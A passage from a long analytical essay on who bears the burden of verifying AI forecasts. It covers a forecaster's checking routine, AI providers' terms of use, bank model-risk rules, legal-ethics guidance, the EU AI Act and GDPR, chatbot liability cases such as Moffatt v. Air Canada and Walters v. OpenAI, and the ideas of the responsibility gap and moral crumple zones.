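She should change the forecast only if she can name a fact that the system lacked or got wrong, and the size of the change should match the evidence. If the outage turns out not to have happened, she lowers the forecast to about 21%, but she doesn't take off another ten points just because she now trusts the system less. If she thinks the rest of the forecast is unreliable too, she can run the system again with the corrected facts.

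A reviewer benefits from writing down her own estimate before she sees the system's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends settling in advance when to obtain independent judgements, how to investigate disagreements, and when to accept an AI's recommendation automatically. If she wrote 20% and the system gives 45%, she should look for a fact missing from one of the estimates. Averaging the two makes sense only if her past forecasts show that her input makes the system's forecasts more accurate.

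The decision also depends on information that the forecast may not include, such as how large a loss the company could survive. The manager should set the 30% threshold before she sees the forecast, so that she isn't tempted to move it afterwards.

For each forecast, she should record:

- the question, its resolution rule, and the system's original probability
- her own earlier estimate and any adjusted probability, with the reason for the change
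- each fact she checked, what she found, and how long it took
- her decision and, later, the outcome

This record lets her score the original and adjusted forecasts on the same questions. If her adjustments typically move a forecast by 20 points and improve the Brier score by 0.05 on average, she needs about 60 adjusted forecasts for that gain to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and about 125 for a good chance of detecting it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need opportunities to learn to adapt how they work with an AI, and a scored record provides one. If the original forecasts keep scoring better, she should stop adjusting them on instinct but continue the checks that have found false reports.

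## What contracts, professional rules and law require of users

The manager checked the 45% because a wrong forecast could cost her company money. Other people have to check a model's output whether or not checking saves them money. Regulators expect large banks to test their models, courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and European Union law limits the use of automated scores in decisions about people. A company that forecasts its own fuel costs has far fewer duties, and most of them come from its contract with the model's provider.

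### The providers' terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, in force since 1 January 2026, covers individual users of ChatGPT in most of the world. It requires them to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. Users also accept that they should not rely on output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contains the same clauses for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

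Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 8 October 2025, has stricter wording for individual users of Claude, who should not rely on any output without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic also warns them that output may seem accurate because it is detailed or specific. This warning is useful for forecasts that come with long arguments.

Businesses that build products on Claude sign Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to 17 June 2025. The terms require them to judge whether output suits their purpose and to tell their own users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them. A start-up that sells forecasts made with Claude has therefore promised Anthropic to warn its customers. One version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating output.

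Google's wording is looser. In the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company asks developers to use discretion before relying on content and tells them not to rely on the service for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Its help page for Gemini app users, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, repeats the advice and adds that users should double-check responses about people.

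All these clauses suit statements of fact better than forecasts. The manager can confirm that the refinery closed, but she can't confirm a forecast of 45% in the same way, even after the winter is over. None of the three companies asks its users to measure a model's error over many forecasts, so a user can probably comply with these clauses without any of the validation that Denning wants.

### Decisions about people

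OpenAI's terms for individual users are much stricter when a forecast concerns a person. They forbid using output about someone for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, and list credit, employment, housing and insurance decisions as examples. A landlord who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account to ask how likely an applicant is to fall behind with the rent, and turns her down because of the answer, breaks this term even if he checked every fact.

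OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply across the company's services, are less strict. The version effective from 20 November 2026 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, employment and insurance without human review. A business whose contract lacks the outright ban could therefore use a forecast like the landlord's if a person reviews it and the law allows it.

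Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review a high-risk recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates this version to 12 November 2026. The reviewer remains responsible for the result and must have the authority to change it, the training or experience to evaluate the output, and any licence the law requires. The business must also tell the individual concerned that it used AI. The policy covers loan decisions and the credit scores behind them, insurance pricing, hiring, and personal recommendations to buy or sell particular investments.

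According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, an earlier version of these requirements applied only where output reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current ones apply to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic lets a company skip the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, but approving a loan is not one of them. Business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual are exempt from all the requirements, so the fuel forecast needs no qualified reviewer.

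Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid relying on Claude to buy or sell securities, or to get advice about commodities, derivatives and other financial products. Diesel is a commodity, but a fixed-price contract with a fuel supplier is probably outside the clause, because Anthropic's stated reason, that it is not a broker-dealer or registered investment adviser, suggests that it had investments in mind. The clause would be much more likely to apply if the manager hedged with diesel futures instead, using advice from a consumer account. OpenAI bars the use of its services for real-money gambling but doesn't specify whether that includes bets on prediction markets.

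A user who breaks the terms can lose her account, and even one who follows them is unlikely to recover the cost of a bad decision from the provider. For individuals, OpenAI excludes lost profits and limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same $100 but counts only six months of payments. To the extent local law allows these limits, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. European consumers have more protection from OpenAI, which promises them reasonable skill and care and applies its cap only to business use.

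### Duties to people outside the contract

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Suppose a consultant uses ChatGPT to forecast diesel prices and sells the forecast to 40 haulage firms without checking it. He has broken his promise to OpenAI, which can close his account. In most legal systems, the firms can't sue him for breaking that promise, because he didn't make it to them. Any claim they have must be based on their own contracts with him or on the general law of negligence. He could also follow all of OpenAI's terms and still owe the firms compensation, because his contract with OpenAI can't take away their rights.

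A business that uses OpenAI's services under the *Terms of Use* also agrees, as far as the law permits, to cover OpenAI's costs when third parties bring claims over that use. If one of the haulage firms sued OpenAI over the consultant's use of its services, the consultant might have to pay those costs.

It is less clear whether a court would let a provider rely on its terms against someone harmed by bad output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* discusses an earlier version of OpenAI's rule against giving others tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. A commentator quoted in the article believes the company meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. According to the article, whether the wording will work as a legal defence remains to be seen.

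### Bank rules on models

Bank regulators have long asked for something close to what Denning demands. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and a bank with a faulty model can lose money for years before anyone notices.

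SR 11-7 generally called for a model's validators to be independent of the people who built or used it and to have no stake in whether it passed. They also needed enough expertise to find the model's faults and enough authority to get them corrected. If the fuel manager's company followed this guidance, someone other than the employee who chose the forecasting service would score it.

Validation began before the bank relied on the model, with the theory and data behind it. The bank then had to monitor the model in use, because a change in customers or markets could make it unsuitable. Monitoring included recording overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's answer aside. Under SR 11-7, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were a sign that the model might need rebuilding. The manager's record of original and adjusted forecasts would serve the same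 purpose.

Banks also had to compare predictions with what happened, a check regulators call outcomes analysis. If a model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank could expect about 200 defaults. If 300 defaulted, it had to find out why.

Buying a model from a supplier did not remove these duties. If the supplier kept the model's workings secret, a bank could compare it with other models and change the inputs to see how the output responded. Both methods work on a language model that runs on someone else's computers.

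On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is meant mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that, of the three regulators involved, the Federal Reserve and the OCC had set no such threshold before, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had used $1 billion.

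According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but it does apply to other AI models. It therefore excludes the technology Denning was writing about, although no other American rules come closer to what he demanded. It covers a large bank's use of XGBoost, the decision-tree method from the takeover study, to predict defaults, but not the use of a language model to estimate the same probability.

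Sullivan & Cromwell notes that language models in banks are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, and that the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them. Those expectations are much less specific about how a bank should measure a forecast's error.

The guidance is also weak where it does apply. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank won't be criticized just for skipping a recommended test, but it could still be criticized for unsafe practices if it ignores the guidance and then loses money because of a bad model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

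The UK's approach is stricter. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to calculate their required capital using their own models. These firms have to keep an inventory of models and rank them by risk, put a named senior manager in charge, validate models independently, and limit the use of models that perform badly.

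SS1/23's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs. It covers a language model that estimates the chance of default, and the PRA made no exception for generative AI. The statement sets expectations rather than detailed rules, but the PRA can require a bank to correct serious weaknesses, and the named manager is accountable for them.

### Lawyers, invented cases and failed forecasts

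Lawyers' duty to check their work predates language models. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how that duty applies to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules of conduct that most American states have adopted in some form, and state authorities can discipline lawyers who break their state's version.

Under the ABA's guidance, how much independent review a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants a model to summarise several hundred contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already compared its summaries of a smaller group with the contracts themselves and found them accurate. The ABA thus accepts that validating a tool can reduce the amount of verification a user must do, which none of the providers' terms spells out.

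Under Opinion 512, a lawyer should also consult the client if a model's output will influence a significant decision. One of the ABA's examples is a lawyer who uses AI to evaluate how a lawsuit may end. If the lawyer wants to reject a settlement because a model estimated a 70% chance of winning, the client should know where that estimate came from.

The best-known court sanction, in *Mata v. Avianca*, came a year before the opinion. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over an injury filed a brief citing judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied yes. The passenger's lawyers at first stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers and the court couldn't find them. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared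 on the invented opinions. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

Sanctions like this one punish people for citing invented sources, not for failed forecasts. Anyone with a legal database can find out, on the day a lawyer files a document, that a decision it cites does not exist. If the lawyer tells a client that the chance of winning is 70% and the client loses, the loss alone does not show that anyone did anything wrong.

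The English case *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* concerned a sales forecast made by people rather than a model. Esso estimated that a petrol station with pumps facing the main road would reach sales of about 200,000 gallons a year. Local planners then insisted on a layout that hid the pumps from passing drivers, but Esso did not revise the figure. An experienced Esso representative gave it to Philip Mardon, a prospective tenant, who thought it was too high but deferred to the company's experience. He sold 78,000 gallons in the first 15 months.

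The Court of Appeal held Esso liable in 1976 because it had special knowledge, knew that Mardon would rely on its figure of 200,000 gallons, and had failed to take reasonable care in preparing it. Esso had not guaranteed those sales. On that reasoning, a court would look at how the consultant with the 40 haulage firms arrived at his 45%. He would be in serious difficulty if he had passed on an invented refinery outage that one phone call would have exposed, but would have a much better defence if the outage was real, his system had a good record, and prices failed to rise. Courts in other countries may set a different standard, and the 1976 case does not settle how much checking a language model needs.

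### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers. It applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, such as asking a chatbot whether to fill up the family car today or next week. The fuel manager's company is a deployer if it is in the EU.

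The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act, including Article 4 on AI literacy. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that every person reaches a certain level, as KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The manager's company might meet this duty with a short course on invented sources and overconfident percentages. Article 4 doesn't require anyone to check a particular forecast.

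The heavier duties concern high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, though the film-trivia experiments suggest that this will be hard.

Article 26 covers the deployer. A company that uses a high-risk system must

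- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the system, and tell the provider and the authorities if it presents a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

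If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people in one of the high-risk areas the Act lists, the company must also tell those people that it is using the system. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Act's nearest equivalent to Denning's validation is Article 15, which requires providers to make high-risk systems appropriately accurate and to state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. A bank that buys such a system to predict defaults should therefore receive accuracy figures with it.

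Few companies have to comply with these articles yet. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the amendments also added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

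Whether a prediction is high-risk depends mostly on whom it concerns and what someone will use it for, rather than on the system's accuracy or the amount of money at stake.

| Prediction | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Whether a person will repay a loan | High-risk |
| A person's future health costs, to price health insurance | High-risk |
| Which applicant will do best in a job, to decide whom to hire | High-risk |
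| Whether a person will commit a crime, based only on profiling or personality traits | Prohibited since February 2025 |
| Whether a supplier that is a limited company will go bankrupt | Not high-risk as a credit score |
| The price of diesel next winter | Not high-risk when used to plan a company's costs |
| How many machines a company will sell in December | Not high-risk |

The credit-scoring category would cover the supplier if it were a self-employed driver, because the category covers natural persons, including those who run a business in their own name. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from that category. Some systems in a listed area are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only do a narrow preparatory task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has issued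 draft guidelines on such classifications, which may clarify some borderline cases.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties, even if it built nothing. From December 2027, for example, a lender that prompts an ordinary chatbot to score loan applicants could have to document the accuracy of the resulting scoring system.

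### When a probability counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits some forecasts about people. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For years companies could argue that Article 22 did not apply to a score, because a score only informs a decision that someone else makes.

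SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and sells it to lenders. One lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details, including the weight of each factor, as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023.

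The Court held that producing the probability is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that, without this reading, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it had not refused the loan itself, and the bank could not properly explain the score to the applicant because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

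Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Companies that breach these rights risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how SCHUFA calculated the score. Suppose a company uses a language model to estimate the chance that tenants will stop paying, and sells the percentages to landlords who reject nearly everyone above 20%. The company would be in much the same position as SCHUFA, even if a landlord signed each rejection. The Court did not specify how heavily the landlords must rely on the score, so the company can't rely on a few overrides to protect itself. It would do better to ensure that someone considers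 other evidence and regularly changes the outcome when that evidence warrants it.

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a statistical program's rating of him as a high risk for reoffending. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the program's method because the company that made it kept it secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It ruled that judges could consider such scores, which must come with written warnings about their limits, but could not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

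Both courts asked how much weight a person or company may give to a probability about someone else, a question that arises even when the forecasting system is accurate. Neither asked whether the forecast had come true.

### Where the rules overlap and where they stop

The rules differ most in what they ask people to check and in what happens if they don't.

| Source of the duty | Who has it | What they must do | If they fail |
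|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' terms | Users and business customers | Evaluate output before using it | They can lose access |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Manage the risk of their models, except generative and agentic AI | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance itself |
| UK statement SS1/23 | Firms with approval for their own capital models | Validate models independently and monitor them | The regulator can demand corrections |
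| US rules for lawyers | Lawyers | Check output as the tool and task require | Discipline or court sanctions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Oversee and monitor the system, and check the data they control | Fines |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make solely automated decisions about people | Have a legal basis and respect the right to human review | Fines and claims for compensation |

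Apart from the bank guidance, most of these rules concern checks on single outputs or decisions. Few people outside banking have a specific duty to find out how often a system is wrong, although the rules for providers of high-risk systems will extend that duty from late 2027. A careful user would find out the error rate first, because she needs it to judge how closely to check the next answer. The ABA is unusual in connecting the error rate to the checking of individual answers.

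The rules also protect other people far more than they protect users from their own mistakes. A lender in the EU that automatically refuses someone a €500 loan must comply with Article 22, but no specific rule on AI forecasts prevents the fuel manager from losing 100,000 of her company's money on an untested percentage. There are reasonable grounds for this difference, since the company chose the system and can stop using it, while the loan applicant has no such choice.

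For the fuel purchase, she has to follow the provider's terms. If her company is in the EU, it has to support her AI literacy. She also owes her employer ordinary care in her work, as she would if the 45% had come from a newspaper. No regulator requires her to test the model on several hundred questions or to phone the refinery.

Her position would change if she asked the same system which of her drivers is most likely to leave within a year and used the answers to decide whom to promote. That could breach the terms of an individual ChatGPT account. With Claude, a qualified person would have to review each recommendation, and the company would have to tell the drivers that it had used AI. In the EU, this would be a high-risk use from December 2027, and the drivers could already invoke Article 22 if she simply followed the ranking.

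## Who should bear the burden of verification

If the 45% is badly wrong, the manager's company loses the money and she may have to explain why. Denning writes that people who use language models must independently verify them before making decisions, and that anyone who acts on an unverified model "will still be held responsible".

This conclusion combines three claims: that others hold users responsible, that they should, and that users can do the checking. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company could unfairly hold a clerk responsible by dismissing him for missing an error that no clerk could have found.

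In practice, users bear most of the burden of verification. Courts have fined lawyers for submitting material that a chatbot made up, and providers' terms make users responsible for evaluating the output and limit the provider's liability. But a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake, even though the customer had not checked the answer.

The claim about ability is hard to reconcile with the rest of Denning's article. He tells users to verify "the models", not just single answers, yet he considers it unlikely that anyone can validate them well enough. If he is right, users can't do what he asks, and the only responsible choice is not to use the models. The demand can be met for forecasts with resolution rules, but someone has to do the work and pay for it.

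### The case for and against the user

The manager chose the question, and only she knows what depends on the answer. A forecast of 45% when the real chance is 25% costs her 5,000 on average, but it would cost nothing for a company with a threshold of 10% or 60%, because the company would make the same decision either way. The provider can't see these thresholds. The manager also controls the decision and can ignore the forecast. If the provider refunded every loss, she would have little reason to phone the refinery.

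The user, however, can't inspect the model, and access to its internals would not help her much, since what a neural network has learned is spread over its connection weights. She may also lack the knowledge to judge its reasons, which is often why people ask a model. For example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer is needed in places without a pathologist because no expert there can check every result.

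That objection has more force against validation than against checking a fact, because phoning a refinery is much easier than forecasting the price of diesel. Suppose a proper trial takes 300 questions, at 20 minutes each to write, run and settle. That is 100 hours, or 4,000 if her time costs 40 an hour. Suppose also there is a 20% chance that events the system forecasts at 45% happen only 25% of the time. If so, finding this out would save her 5,000 on a decision, so the trial is worth 1,000 per decision on average. To recover what she spent, she would need to make at least four such decisions before the provider changed the model.

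A hundred companies in her position would spend 400,000 on separate trials to save a total of 100,000. One shared trial would cost 4,000 and save the same 100,000, provided they all use the system in the same way. Making each user validate a model is usually wasteful, even if they can all do it.

### Judging a forecast by its outcome

Suppose the manager pays 30,000 to fix the price, diesel does not rise, and her director says the 45% forecast was wrong. Even if the forecast was exactly right, there was a 55% chance of no rise. If the director had thought the real chance was equally likely to be 45% or 25%, a winter without a rise should increase his confidence in 25% only from 50% to 58%. The failure of a 95% forecast is stronger evidence of error, because it is four times as likely if the real chance was 80% as it is if the chance was 95%.

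Blame therefore has to depend on how she made and checked the forecast. The director can ask whether she asked the system the exact question, whether it had a track record on similar questions, whether she checked the facts that could have changed her decision, and whether she set her threshold beforehand. By the same standard, a manager who checked nothing deserves criticism even if she was lucky.

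Providers can score thousands of forecasts, which is enough to rule out bad luck, so it is fair to hold them responsible for their results. Someone with only one forecast can't rule out luck, so it is fair to judge her only on her conduct.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, which gives her control, so she accepts responsibility for the consequences when she uses it. If a construction flaw makes the machine behave differently from what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

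Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The building's operator gave no command that caused it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

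One reply is that people can control whether they use an unpredictable machine, even if they can't control what it does. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter. For forecasts, it is close to the main issue, because the manager knows the system can be wrong and decides how far to rely on it.

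Philosophers also distinguish several kinds of responsibility that Matthias mostly treats together. A person may deserve blame, owe an explanation, have a duty to prevent the next failure, or owe compensation. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the stranded executive, but the law could still make the manufacturer pay, and the building's operator could have to explain what happened.

The gap is also narrower for a forecast than for a lift. A forecast does nothing until someone acts on it, so a person at the company still has to decide whether to sign the fuel contract after seeing the 45%. If the company let the system sign contracts by itself, Matthias's argument would apply much more strongly. A user who can keep a fixed version of a model can also test it, whereas his lift keeps changing while people ride in it. He would answer that even a fixed network is a black box, and that tests show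 only how it behaves.

Matthias dismisses statistical records on similar grounds. He says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this guarantees nothing about any single error and so does not settle who is responsible for it. His dismissal seems too hasty for forecasts, because a provider that gives a probability commits only to being calibrated. If the provider can show that its 45% forecasts of a price rise are calibrated, and prices then fail to rise, there is no error for which anyone is responsible.

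### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame someone anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper reported in a headline that the accident was mainly due to human error. Later inquiries found that the control room was poorly designed, and it emerged that managers had ordered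 shortcuts in testing and ignored a recurring fault.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Yet the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

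Companies can easily put people who review forecasts in the same position. Suppose an analyst has to approve 200 forecasts in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. He approves one that relies on an invented event, and the company loses money. His signature is on the approval, but the company chose the system and set the pace. People readily accept fluent advice, so his review was unlikely to catch many errors.

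Elish points out that the nearest person does not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer's software. The technicians had seen a display indicating that the machine had delivered no dose. Elish limits her argument to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability.

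Another objection is that people with limited control still have some control. The Uber driver was looking down shortly before the crash, possibly at her phone. Elish's concept explains why blame tends to fall on such a person, but not how much she deserves, which depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to act differently. The analyst with 200 forecasts can probably claim to be a crumple zone. The fuel manager can't claim this if she doesn't phone the refinery, since she has weeks to decide and is free to reject the forecast.

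### What a company owes for its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for a purely financial loss.

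The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The ruling conflicts with a blanket rule that users must verify everything. It also puts the duty on Air Canada, which could meet it with less effort by correcting the answer once for all its customers.

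The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is a modest precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, it slightly extends earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether better-documented terms would have protected the airline.

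A forecast is also very different from a refund policy, which Air Canada could know with certainty. Suppose a fuel supplier's chatbot tells the manager that she can cancel a fixed-price contract within a week for 2,000. If the supplier then refuses, her case is much like Moffatt's. But if the chatbot instead puts the chance of a price rise at 45% and prices stay flat, she can't show that the statement was false. She would have to show that the supplier was careless, for instance by never testing the chatbot's forecasts, and that it was reasonable for her to rely on a company with fuel to sell.

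### What a warning changes

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia gave warnings considerable weight. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. It first replied that it couldn't open his link, but after further requests it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025.

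The court gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT invents things, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

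Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that such a rule would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As Goldman's blog notes, judging OpenAI by its industry's standards favours a company large enough to set them.

Walters sued over a false statement about him. A user who loses money on a forecast would bring a different claim, but the provider could still borrow the court's reasoning about warnings. It could argue that a user who has seen the warnings can't reasonably take an answer as fact, and so can't reasonably rely on it. Without reasonable reliance, a claim like Moffatt's fails.

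It is uncertain how far courts will accept this. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as people come to trust AI and build it into their work, it may become harder to assume that users disbelieve an answer because they were warned. In her view, the test will be a case in which people relied heavily on a false answer or spread it widely. The law firm Benesch points to a later suit, *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025 over a chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault.

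There are good reasons not to let a general warning decide who must check a model's forecasts. A notice that any answer may be wrong takes the provider almost no effort and doesn't help the manager decide which answers to check. She would act differently if the provider told her that, in a test on fuel prices, events the model gave a 45% chance happened 25% of the time. A provider that has given her such figures has a much stronger case that she should bear the remaining risk.

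### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the provider's computers, and treats an AI provider as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. They cover only these kinds of damage:

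- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

A purely financial loss from a bad forecast is not among them. Only natural persons can claim, which also rules out the fuel company. A private investor who loses her savings by relying on a model's share-price forecast cannot claim under the directive either. Lost income counts only if it results from damage on the list, such as an injury. People with purely financial losses have to rely on contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

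A forecast can still lead to damage that the directive covers. Suppose an AI system that controls a family's heating predicts a mild night and switches the boiler off, and the pipes freeze and burst. The family could claim for the damage to their home if the system was defective. If they had switched the boiler off themselves after asking a chatbot about the weather, the chatbot's provider might argue that it had only supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The recital on this point mentions media files and e-books but not a chatbot's answers.

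The system would be defective if it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. One missed frost would not prove that, because even an excellent system will sometimes miss one. The family would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. They could ask a court for access to relevant evidence held by the manufacturer, which might include the system's forecasting record. The court could also ease the burden of proof if technical difficulties made the case excessively hard to prove.

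Warnings protect a manufacturer much less under the directive than they protected OpenAI in Georgia, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The EU has therefore largely closed Matthias's gap when it comes to compensation for the listed kinds of damage, without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

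### Dividing the work

Matthias's remarks on manuals suggest a fairer arrangement than leaving all verification to the user. The operator of an ordinary machine can accept responsibility because the manufacturer has told her what to expect. The equivalent for a forecasting system would be a scored record of how often events happened at each forecast probability, for each type of question. The deployer would then validate the system for its own use, and the user would check individual forecasts.

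| Work | Cost | Knowledge | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
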